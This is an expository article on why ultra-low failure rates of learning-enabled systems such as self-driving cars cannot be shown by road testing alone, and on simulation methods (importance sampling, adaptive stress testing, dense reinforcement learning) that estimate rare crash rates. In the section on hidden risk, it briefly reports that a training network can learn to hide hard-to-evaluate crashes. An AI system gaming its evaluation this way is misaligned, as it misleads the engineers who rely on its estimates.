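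In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) equate the average error rate with the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, provided that each possible input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. This distribution of inputs is called the operational profile. Engineers can test rare inputs more often than they occur if they weight the results to compensate, as in importance sampling, but they still need to know the profile.

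### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether better test methods could avoid these large numbers. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets this target runs for 1.14 million years on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average to appear.

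They also converted the target into a failure rate per input. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To meet the target, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. The conversion assumes that any wrong output is a system failure, which is too strict for a system whose camera films the same pedestrian many times.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only when the system handles few inputs. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to wait 1.3 years for a failure at the target rate. Flight control needs ten or more inputs a second, and the computer is usually busy for most of that time, so the tests can't run much faster than real time.

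Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that take longest to find.

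Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with Bayesian statistics, in which a probability measures how strongly someone should believe something given the evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate, λ, over another. After t hours without a failure, each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives a simple result:

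Probability of surviving another s hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand without one, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours beforehand. The argument considers only the software's inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network and a hand-written program.

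### Evidence from earlier versions

All these calculations assume that the system does not change during the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. To be confident in the repaired program, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure or show by other means that the repair did no damage.

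Engineers can often trace which parts of a hand-written program a change affects. Retraining a neural network can change all its parameters, and so can change how it responds to situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives a new model every month. If none of the evidence from earlier models applies to the new one, a month without a death only shows that the current model's death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, almost 28 times the human rate.

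Some of the earlier evidence still applies to a new model, since successive models usually behave alike. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new model to check that it still handles them. But the recordings contain few rare hazards, and they cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the new model had steered differently. The National Academies recommend continuous improvement to deal with new situations, but each update makes the miles already driven weaker evidence about the current model.

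### Adding prior evidence

Before a car has driven millions of miles, its engineers already have some confidence in its safety from design, analysis and earlier tests. Strigini considers it more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to that confidence. Conservative Bayesian methods calculate this without requiring engineers to put a probability on every possible failure rate. The engineers state only what they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with what they stated.

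For example, suppose that engineers are 90 percent confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, h. The least favourable case puts the 90 percent at exactly h/10 and the other 10 percent just above h. After m miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then:

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(−0.1hm) / e^(−hm) = 9e^(0.9hm)

The engineers reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after the car has driven about 76 million miles, little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. However, if they start with 50 percent confidence, they need about 300 million miles. If they are 90 percent confident only that the car is no worse than a human driver, then in the least favourable case its failure rate is almost exactly h under both possibilities. The engineers cannot tell the two apart by driving, so their confidence stays at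 90 percent however far the car goes.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial confidence, which needs its own justification. One possible justification is the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n earlier products of a development process met their target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent. But this applies only if the earlier products had an equally strict target, someone established that they met it, and the new product resembles them. After further work on the method, Strigini concludes that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

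### Redundant channels and shared errors

Engineers have long built reliable hardware by using several less reliable parts in parallel. Suppose that three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million and that the system takes a majority vote. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong. If the versions fail independently, this happens on about three inputs in 10¹², or about once in 100 million hours at one input a second. Testing a single version to one failure in a million inputs is feasible, so if failures are independent, redundancy seems to avoid the need to test the whole system to a far lower rate.

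If all three versions always failed on the same inputs, though, the system would be no better than a single version and would fail more than 300,000 times as often as it would with independent failures. Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot settle which assumption is closer to the truth. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, roughly a thousand times more often than if they failed independently. A 100-year test would probably include no joint failure.

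Less reliable programs fail often enough to study. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of one program. As Butler and Finelli describe it, each version processed a million inputs and, on average, failed on 0.07 percent of them. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experiment rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. There has been some debate about the experiment's credibility, but Butler and Finelli note that other researchers confirmed the finding. Such experiments can detect shared errors, but they cannot rule them out for two highly reliable versions.

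Versions of a program can fail together because their programmers made the same mistake, but also because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one in a million. Even if the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, so that the versions fail independently within the hard inputs, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

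This is a strong reason to expect models trained on similar data to share blind spots. If two pedestrian detectors are trained on the same recordings, any rare situation missing from those recordings is likely to be hard for both. Collecting separate recordings for each detector helps less than expected, because a situation that is rare everywhere will be missing from both sets. Knight and Leveson's experiment used programs written by people, so its figures do not carry over to neural networks. Engineers can measure how often two models fail together while such failures are common, but they face Butler and Finelli's problem again at the rates that safety requires.

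Redundancy still helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single one. The gain should be larger when the channels tend to fail on different inputs. For instance, fog obscures a camera's view much more than a radar's, although both models may still fail on an object that is new to them.

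A learned component can also work alongside a channel so simple that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues call this "possible perfection" and consider it unlikely for neural networks, whose failures are too easy to find. Suppose the learned channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99 percent confident that a simple emergency brake has no design fault. The probability that the learned channel fails on a demand and a design fault makes the brake fail too is then at most one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities is justified here because whether the brake's design contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. Justifying the 99 percent is hard, and is realistic only for functions that engineers can specify completely.

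### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine design analysis, simulation, road tests, redundancy and plans for monitoring, so no single kind of evidence has to support the whole claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. The National Academies explain that it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. Developers must define the operating conditions, argue that their data and tests cover them, and keep looking for surprises once the product is in use, but the standard does not prescribe a number of test miles.

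ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles without any malfunction, such as when a working camera and working software fail to recognise a pedestrian. Developers have to make the hazardous scenarios they know about acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is small enough. Sahu and Carlan note that the standard requires datasets to approximate the real world well but offers no practical guidance on collecting them. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, covers data in more detail. It treats a dataset as something to engineer, with its own safety requirements, checks for gaps and errors, and maintenance. Before it was published, Bensalem and colleagues complained that the standards of the time gave only high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation.

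Littlewood and Strigini doubt that combining evidence can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They calculate that a good development process followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Results from the simulator, the test set and the monitor may also be less independent than they look, because all three leave out any hazard that nobody has thought of.

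It may be better to design the whole system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s that barred claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Separate protection had to provide the rest of the safety. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, which is feasible in a test programme.

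### Probabilistic guarantees

A mathematical proof would make counting failures unnecessary. Researchers can prove that some neural networks will give the same answer after any small change to an image's pixels. But in 2025 the National Academies judged that the networks these methods can handle are orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models. Small pixel changes also describe fog and snow poorly. And any proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out the cause of an accident.

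He and colleagues therefore propose that engineers show that a system's residual risk is below a threshold, which is a weaker claim than safety in every scenario. They define residual risk as the share of scenarios in which the system fails, with each scenario weighted by how often it occurs. The thresholds they mention include 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft. By the rule of three, the robot must handle about 30,000 items without a failure, which takes 50 hours at ten items a minute. Accepting a probability instead of certainty does not in itself reduce the three billion hours needed for the aircraft.

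Only more efficient sampling or simulation can shorten the testing, and both depend on the assumed distribution of scenarios. He and colleagues acknowledge that simulator testing can seriously underestimate the risk when the simulator differs from the real world. They suggest assuming the worst reasonable behaviour for hard-to-predict influences, such as people who interfere with a robot. This assumption makes the guarantee safer to rely on but harder to obtain.

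Engineers can also break an accident into steps that are common enough to measure. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model how often a car meets a hazard that requires braking, how often its perception system overlooks the hazard, and how often an accident follows. If a hazard arises once an hour, the car overlooks one in 1,000, and one in 100 of those leads to an accident, the accident rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which the paper gives as the approximate rate for human drivers in Germany. Confirming that rate directly would take about 300,000 hours without an accident, while measuring each of the three steps would take far less data.

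Multiplying the figures for each step is safe only if the car is no more likely to overlook dangerous hazards than harmless ones. Popov and colleagues reduce this problem by using separate figures for fast and slow driving, and for intersections and the roads between them. But each split leaves less data in each category. Their recordings contain 2,870 cases of a fast-moving car starting to brake between intersections, but only two within an intersection.

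## Simulation experiments that search for and count rare failures

A crash in a simulator harms nobody, and engineers can make the surrounding drivers brake, swerve or run red lights as often as they like. They use simulators to find failures for developers to fix and to estimate how often failures would occur in normal operation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes these aims as falsification and failure probability estimation. One simulated crash can expose a bug, but it does not show how often the bug would cause crashes in normal operation.

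### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw situations at random, with the same frequencies as in normal operation, and count the failures. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. If each test fails with probability p, the estimate after n tests has a relative half-width (its margin of error as a fraction of p) of about:

z × √((1 − p) / (np))

For 90 percent confidence, z is 1.645.

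In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car on a two-lane highway. Each test was a drive of 400 metres, and in ordinary traffic the car crashed with a probability of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. For a relative half-width of 0.3, the formula gives:

n = 1.645² × (1 − p) / (0.3² × p) ≈ 30/p ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸

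Feng and colleagues report the same number. The tests would cover 76 million kilometres and contain about 30 crashes. Greater precision requires more tests. The statistician Art Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate p takes about 100/p tests, or 10¹¹ for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

Feng and colleagues' simulator was fast enough for them to run 234 million plain tests as a check. More detailed simulators are much slower. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took 26 hours to run 2,000 tests of a commercial self-driving truck's software. At that speed, 190 million tests would take almost 300 years on one machine.

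### Adaptive stress testing

A program that searches for failures can easily find useless ones, such as a crash that no driver could avoid because an oncoming car swerved into the lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A disturbance is anything random that affects the system, such as a gust of wind, another driver's manoeuvre or a sensor error. If the disturbance at step t has probability density p(xₜ), the search maximises the product p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … over sequences that end in failure.

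The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards which ones work. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability density as a reward. If the simulation ends in failure, the program also receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the distance between two aircraft at their closest. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure earns the highest total reward. The search requires no information about how the tested system works. The program can control the simulation by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and can replay any failure by reusing the same seeds.

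Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when they had no instruction to follow. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain sampling found no failures.

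Some failures were useful to the developers. In one three-aircraft encounter, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these failures even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other.

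Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then searched for ways to cause one, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. In the other 82 encounters, either no failure was possible or the search missed one, and the result does not show which.

The searches can still help compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. With the same effort in each direction, they found 28 failures unique to ACAS X, from 10 starting positions, and 39 unique to TCAS, from 22. Large plain-sampling studies also found that ACAS X did better, with 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions than TCAS, but only those studies measure the size of the improvement.

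*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced Lee and colleagues' tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures with less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that rewarding a program for likely disturbances may teach it to choose only ordinary ones and never reach a failure. The miss distance normally prevents this by showing the program when it is getting closer, but a suitable measure is not always available. Koren and Kochenderfer used an algorithm designed for sparse rewards and, without using the distance, found collisions with a crossing pedestrian in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none.

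### Hit rates on a commercial truck

Most of these methods had been tried only on simple driving software. Warner and colleagues applied two of them to a planner from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, in a scenario where a car cuts in front of the truck. The disturbances were errors in the truck's estimate of the car's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, whereas a simple textbook driver model collided in 40 percent of runs. By the rule of three, the planner's collision rate under these errors was below 0.15 percent.

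Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. The other method trains a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to produce sequences of position errors. It starts with 500 random sequences, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains the model on those and uses it to generate new ones. After two rounds, about 3 percent of 300 new sequences caused a collision.

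The method with the lower hit rate was in some ways more informative, because the collisions it found were more varied and much more probable under the assumed error distribution. Adaptive stress testing suffered from mode collapse, meaning it kept finding variations on one kind of failure. Its hit rate also depended heavily on the learning algorithm's settings, ranging from 3 to 100 percent in trial runs with the same planner. Warner and colleagues describe both methods as importance sampling but do not convert the hit rates into an estimated crash rate.

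The diffusion model caused nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute five of them to the planner. Avoiding the other four would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of.

They treated their error distribution as the worst that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe. Whether it would be depends on how errors follow one another as well as on their size. Their calculation draws the error at each time step independently, which makes a persistent error in one direction extremely improbable. A misaligned sensor could produce such an error, and a persistent leftward error caused the cut-in collisions.

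### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests, engineers have to correct for the difficulty. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one drive in 10,000 and a car crashes in a tenth of these cases, so its true crash rate is 10⁻⁵ per drive. Engineers simulate a cut-in on half of all drives, 5,000 times as often as in reality, and count each resulting crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 1,000 simulated drives they can expect about 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50/5,000 crashes in 1,000 drives, or 10⁻⁵ per drive. Plain sampling would need about five million drives to produce as many crashes.

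In general, let P(x) be the probability of a situation x in normal operation and q(x) its probability in the tests. The correction W(x) = P(x)/q(x) is the likelihood ratio. If I(x) is 1 when the system fails in situation x and 0 when it does not, the estimated failure rate after n tests is:

(1/n) × [I(x₁)W(x₁) + I(x₂)W(x₂) + … + I(xₙ)W(xₙ)]

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail and P(x) is above zero. Each situation contributes its test probability times its weighted result, q(x) × I(x) × P(x)/q(x), to the average. The q(x) cancels, and summing the remaining P(x) × I(x) over all situations gives the true failure rate. If the tests never include some situation in which the system fails, the sum leaves out its contribution and the estimate is too low.

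The best q would make every test end in failure with the same weight, so a single test would give the exact failure rate. Choosing this q requires already knowing the failure rate, so engineers have to guess where the failures are, and Owen warns that a bad guess can make the variance of the estimate infinite.

Owen's example is a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes about 18 days on average. He wanted the probability that it takes more than 70 days. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average, but a single sample out of 10,000 then carried 43 percent of the total weight, and all 10,000 together gave about as much information as five equally weighted samples. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better, with about 1,200 times less variance than plain sampling.

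The same problem is severe in traffic because a test consists of many small decisions by many drivers. The weight of a test is the product of the likelihood ratios of these decisions. If each of 100 decisions multiplies the weight by either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000. Engineers can limit the weights by drawing some of the tests from normal operation. If they draw a tenth of the tests this way, no weight can exceed 10.

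### Subset simulation

*Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose one simulated drive in ten brings a car within 10 metres of a pedestrian, a tenth of those come within 5 metres, and so on until the sixth step, a collision. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a collision rate of one in a million drives.

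The program runs ordinary tests until enough of them pass the first threshold. It then makes small random changes to these tests and keeps the versions that still pass, which gives a larger set at that level. Some of these will pass the next threshold, and the process repeats. With 1,000 tests per step, the six steps need about 6,000 tests. If the tests were independent, the standard error would be about 23 percent of the collision rate, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million tests to match that precision. The actual reduction in tests is smaller, because tests made by changing earlier ones resemble each other.

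The method assumes that near misses lead towards failures. A car might keep well clear of every pedestrian it detects but hit one it does not detect. The smallest distances in successful drives would then not point towards the failure. *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of the statistical software OpenTURNS, warns that in some cases the estimate does not converge to the true failure probability. It adds that knowing how the system physically behaves can help analysts avoid dramatic errors.

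Some simulators require too much computation to run even a few thousand times. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses such models in engineering, climate science and geophysics. Analysts use a surrogate, an approximation of the simulator that needs less computation, to estimate where failures are likely, and then run the full simulator there.

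### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in traffic, with a neural network choosing when the surrounding vehicles should behave dangerously. To keep the importance weights under control, they changed the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, and only when it could endanger the car being tested. All other vehicles drove as in recorded traffic. Owen similarly lengthened only the tasks that mattered.

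Training such a network is difficult because of the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if no available manoeuvre would change the expected outcome. In practice, they estimated whether a crash was possible within the next second. They deleted the uncritical states from the training data and joined the remaining states into a shorter sequence. They prove that deleting these states makes the gradient less noisy without biasing it.

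In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and hit the car. The simulator recorded a state every tenth of a second, so 28 uncritical states lay between the two manoeuvres. Removing these states puts the manoeuvres next to each other, so the program can more easily learn that the cut-in contributed to the crash.

This example comes from an experiment in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and tried only to cause crashes. The method deleted 80.5 percent of the tests completely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

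Estimating the crash rate required a different reward. In each critical state, the network set the probability that the most dangerous vehicle would carry out a particular hostile manoeuvre. The training tests used a fixed policy that always set this probability to 1 percent. After each training crash, the network received a penalty that grew with the crash's weight under the network's own probabilities. The penalty fell only if the network made the manoeuvres that led to the crash more likely, because this lowered the weight. After training, Feng and colleagues ran the car in traffic that followed the network's probabilities and weighted each crash by its likelihood ratio.

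For the two-lane highway, the number of tests fell from 190 million to an average of 91,000. The table compares this with the other results, all for a relative half-width of 0.3.

| | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m (simulated) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km (simulated) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
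| Roundabout in Germany (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but this reduced the number of tests by a factor of only 2,100. Because of the unequal weights, more crashes are needed for the same precision, so the 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, while plain sampling needs only about 30. The factor of 2,100 also doesn't count the driving needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. Developers can reuse the trained network for several versions of a car, since the same traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining.

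Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results against their 234 million plain tests. The crash rates agreed within the margin of error, as did the distributions of crash types and speeds. At the reported rate, though, the plain tests would have contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but not to show that each type of crash has the right frequency.

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The reduction is much larger than in simulation partly because Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model for these experiments. With the original model, they expected to need around 10,000 laps. The figures for ordinary traffic are calculations, because driving 20 million laps is infeasible. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the experiments tested its planning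 and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

### How a sampling distribution can hide risk

Feng and colleagues also tried on-policy training, in which the network learned from traffic that it controlled instead of traffic controlled by the fixed policy. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the car's crash rate was too low.

If the network never produces a manoeuvre that would cause a crash, on-policy training gives it no example to learn from. The penalty for heavily weighted crashes makes this worse, because a network that controls its own training data can avoid the penalty either by making such a crash more likely, as intended, or by no longer producing it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the network can learn to hide crashes that are difficult to evaluate.

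Owen describes the same kind of error in a much simpler problem with two random variables, where a failure occurs if either exceeds 6. A standard adaptive method moved its samples towards one of the two failure regions, missed the other and underestimated the failure probability by about half.

An unbiased estimate can still be misleading. Suppose that one kind of crash has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in normal traffic and 10⁻⁸ in the tests. Each such crash in the tests has a weight of 100, so the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment. But a single experiment with 100,000 tests has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a crash. In the other 999 cases, the estimate is too low, and the calculated margin of error does not reflect this error because it is based only on the crashes that occurred.

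Engineers can guard against this by including some tests from ordinary traffic, starting the search from different places, or using more than one method. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples. None of these measures can correct an error in P(x), the model of normal operation.

### Behavioural safety assessment

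The Michigan group behind dense reinforcement learning has since built a test that an independent body could apply to any self-driving car without access to its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which assesses behavioural safety, meaning whether a car with no technical fault makes safe decisions in traffic. One part (called the Driver Licensing Test in the study's first version, from 2025) tests specified skills, much like a human driving test. The other part estimates a crash rate by importance sampling in simulated traffic.

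The shortage of failure data also affects the traffic model. Feng and colleagues had modelled ordinary traffic from recordings of real drivers and treated the results as representative of real-world safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recordings contain so few dangerous events that a model learned from them may produce crashes at the wrong rate. They therefore add human error by giving each simulated driver a small probability of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The program adjusts these probabilities until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics.

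*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records. The method tunes the simulated errors to reproduce crash statistics, which makes the match less impressive. The match also does not show that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a self-driving car that behaves in ways people do not.

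A recent version of Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skill tests, where a single collision means failure. It had no collisions in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the runs where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. These percentages come from deliberately selected difficult cases, so they are not crash rates for normal driving.

In about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding vehicles, so perception errors did not contribute to the crashes. They note that Autoware is research software and may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Its crashes were also common enough that, by the 30/p formula, plain sampling would have measured the rate to within 30 percent in about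 10,000 simulated miles. The result shows that the assessment can expose an unsafe system, but it does not test how well the method measures the crash rate of a very safe one.

The laps revealed faults the developers could address. Autoware stopped at a green light for a car approaching a red light, because its prediction module did not account for traffic lights. In a small roundabout, it tried to steer around an entering vehicle and got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The Autoware team fixed this bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

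To calculate how many skill test cases are enough, Part I assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The roundabout bug breaks this assumption because it depends on the exact positions of two vehicles. On a real track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten test cases, five for each of two skills. Even if these cases had been selected at random, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

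### The model of normal operation

Every crash rate estimated in these experiments depends on how often events are assumed to occur in normal operation. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as assumed, crashes involving red-light running receive half the weight they should. Running more tests reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct this error.

Simulators also leave out much of what can go wrong. Feng and colleagues list six kinds of conditions that a complete test would vary, including weather, temporary changes such as roadworks, and digital information, but they mainly varied two, the behaviour of other vehicles and the shape of the road. A mattress falling from a lorry has zero probability in their simulated traffic, both before and after training. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather and other conditions by collecting large amounts of real-world data,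 but data on the rare conditions would still be scarce.

Simulated results can lose accuracy when engineers apply them to the real world, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour, and call closing it one of the most significant challenges for their method. They propose adding software that simulates camera and lidar data, so that tests can include perception. Each simulated image would then have to cause the same mistakes in the car's perception as a real one, and checking this for rare scenes requires real recordings of those scenes.

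## Experiments that train on generated failures or on broader data

A simulated crash can also serve as a training example. Engineers hope that a driving model trained on such crashes will fail less often in rare situations on real roads. To test this properly, they would train the same model for the same time with and without the extra data, then compare both versions on real rare events left out of training. Published experiments seldom do all of this, and most test in a simulator or on ordinary recordings.

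*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common two-stage way of training driving models. Developers first train a network to imitate competent human drivers, using recordings from a large fleet. This network drives naturally in common situations but can struggle in rare ones, where examples are few and people react inconsistently. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning on difficult cases, some recorded by the fleet and some generated. Because this stage rewards safe outcomes instead of similarity to human driving, Nebot and Berrio Perez think it could make cars safer than human drivers. They add that unrealistic simulation, badly chosen rewards and limited computing power can reduce the benefit on real roads.

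### Perturbing recorded scenes

The simplest way to generate data on a dangerous situation is to change a recording of a safe one. Engineers might move the car half a metre towards the kerb, slow down the vehicle ahead or have a pedestrian step out a second earlier, while everything they leave unchanged stays realistic.

Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so a network that learns by imitating them has few examples of how to recover. *SimScale* (2025) generates more examples by displacing the car and working out a suitable path from the new position. It then uses a 3D reconstruction of the street to render what the cameras would have recorded along that path.

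The tests use NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a driving model real camera images and calculates what would have happened if the car had followed the model's planned path. The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress and comfort. SimScale's generated data raised the score by up to 2.9 points on the standard test and by up to 8.6 on the harder navhard test. But half of navhard consists of scenes synthesised with the same kind of 3D reconstruction as SimScale's data, so part of the larger gain may come from training on images with similar visual flaws.

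A small, selected set of generated samples can improve the score almost as much as a much larger set. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) compares several amounts of generated data on the standard test. A planner trained on 85,000 real samples scored 84.8. Adding 237,000 SimScale samples raised this to 87.3, while a method that selects which samples to add reached 87.2 with 50,000. The selected set improved safety slightly less. The failure rate on the part of the score that counts at-fault collisions fell from 2.5 percent to 1.7 percent with the large set and to 2.0 percent with the selected one. Doubling the selected set to 100,000 samples left it at 2.0 percent.

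A driving model that already handles sudden cut-ins well learns little from another one. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a second network to find scene changes that the current driving model handles badly. This network selects a few surrounding road users and changes their speed or when they appear. It can also change the car's own starting state. The driving model then drives through both the original and the altered scene, and a formula scores the threat in each drive from collisions, distances and the time left before a collision. The second network's reward is the increase in threat from the original scene to the altered one.

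After about 4 million kilometres of simulated driving, the model avoided at-fault collisions in 99.8 percent of navhard's original scenes and 96.7 percent of its synthesised ones. The best earlier result Hu and colleagues list for the synthesised scenes is SimScale's 94.5 percent, though SimScale kept the car within the drivable area slightly more often.

A comparison with other training methods would show how much of this comes from targeting the perturbations. Hu and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning reached 85.7 percent on the synthesised scenes, random perturbation 83.2 percent, and perturbation without information about the driving model 91.1 percent. But all 18 figures for these three baselines are identical to those in the same paper for three unrelated published systems. Separate experiments would almost certainly not produce identical figures, so one set is probably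 a mistake. The learning curves provide some separate support for targeting, since the targeted method took 2 million simulated miles to reach a collision reward that ordinary training reached at 4 million.

### Random and adversarial traffic

In domain randomisation, engineers train a model in a simulator and randomly vary settings such as road grip, lighting, camera noise and the behaviour of other drivers from one run to the next. A model that works across thousands of these variations may also work in the real world, since real conditions may amount to one more variation. Engineers then do not need to know the exact grip of a wet road, as long as the true value lies within the range they chose.

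Random variation is a slow way to produce a particular failure. If a crash happens only when the road's grip, the gap to the next car and the timing of a cut-in all fall within the worst tenth of their ranges, only one random run in 1,000 will contain it. Training on varied conditions can also make a model too cautious on a dry road, because its behavior is a compromise between them.

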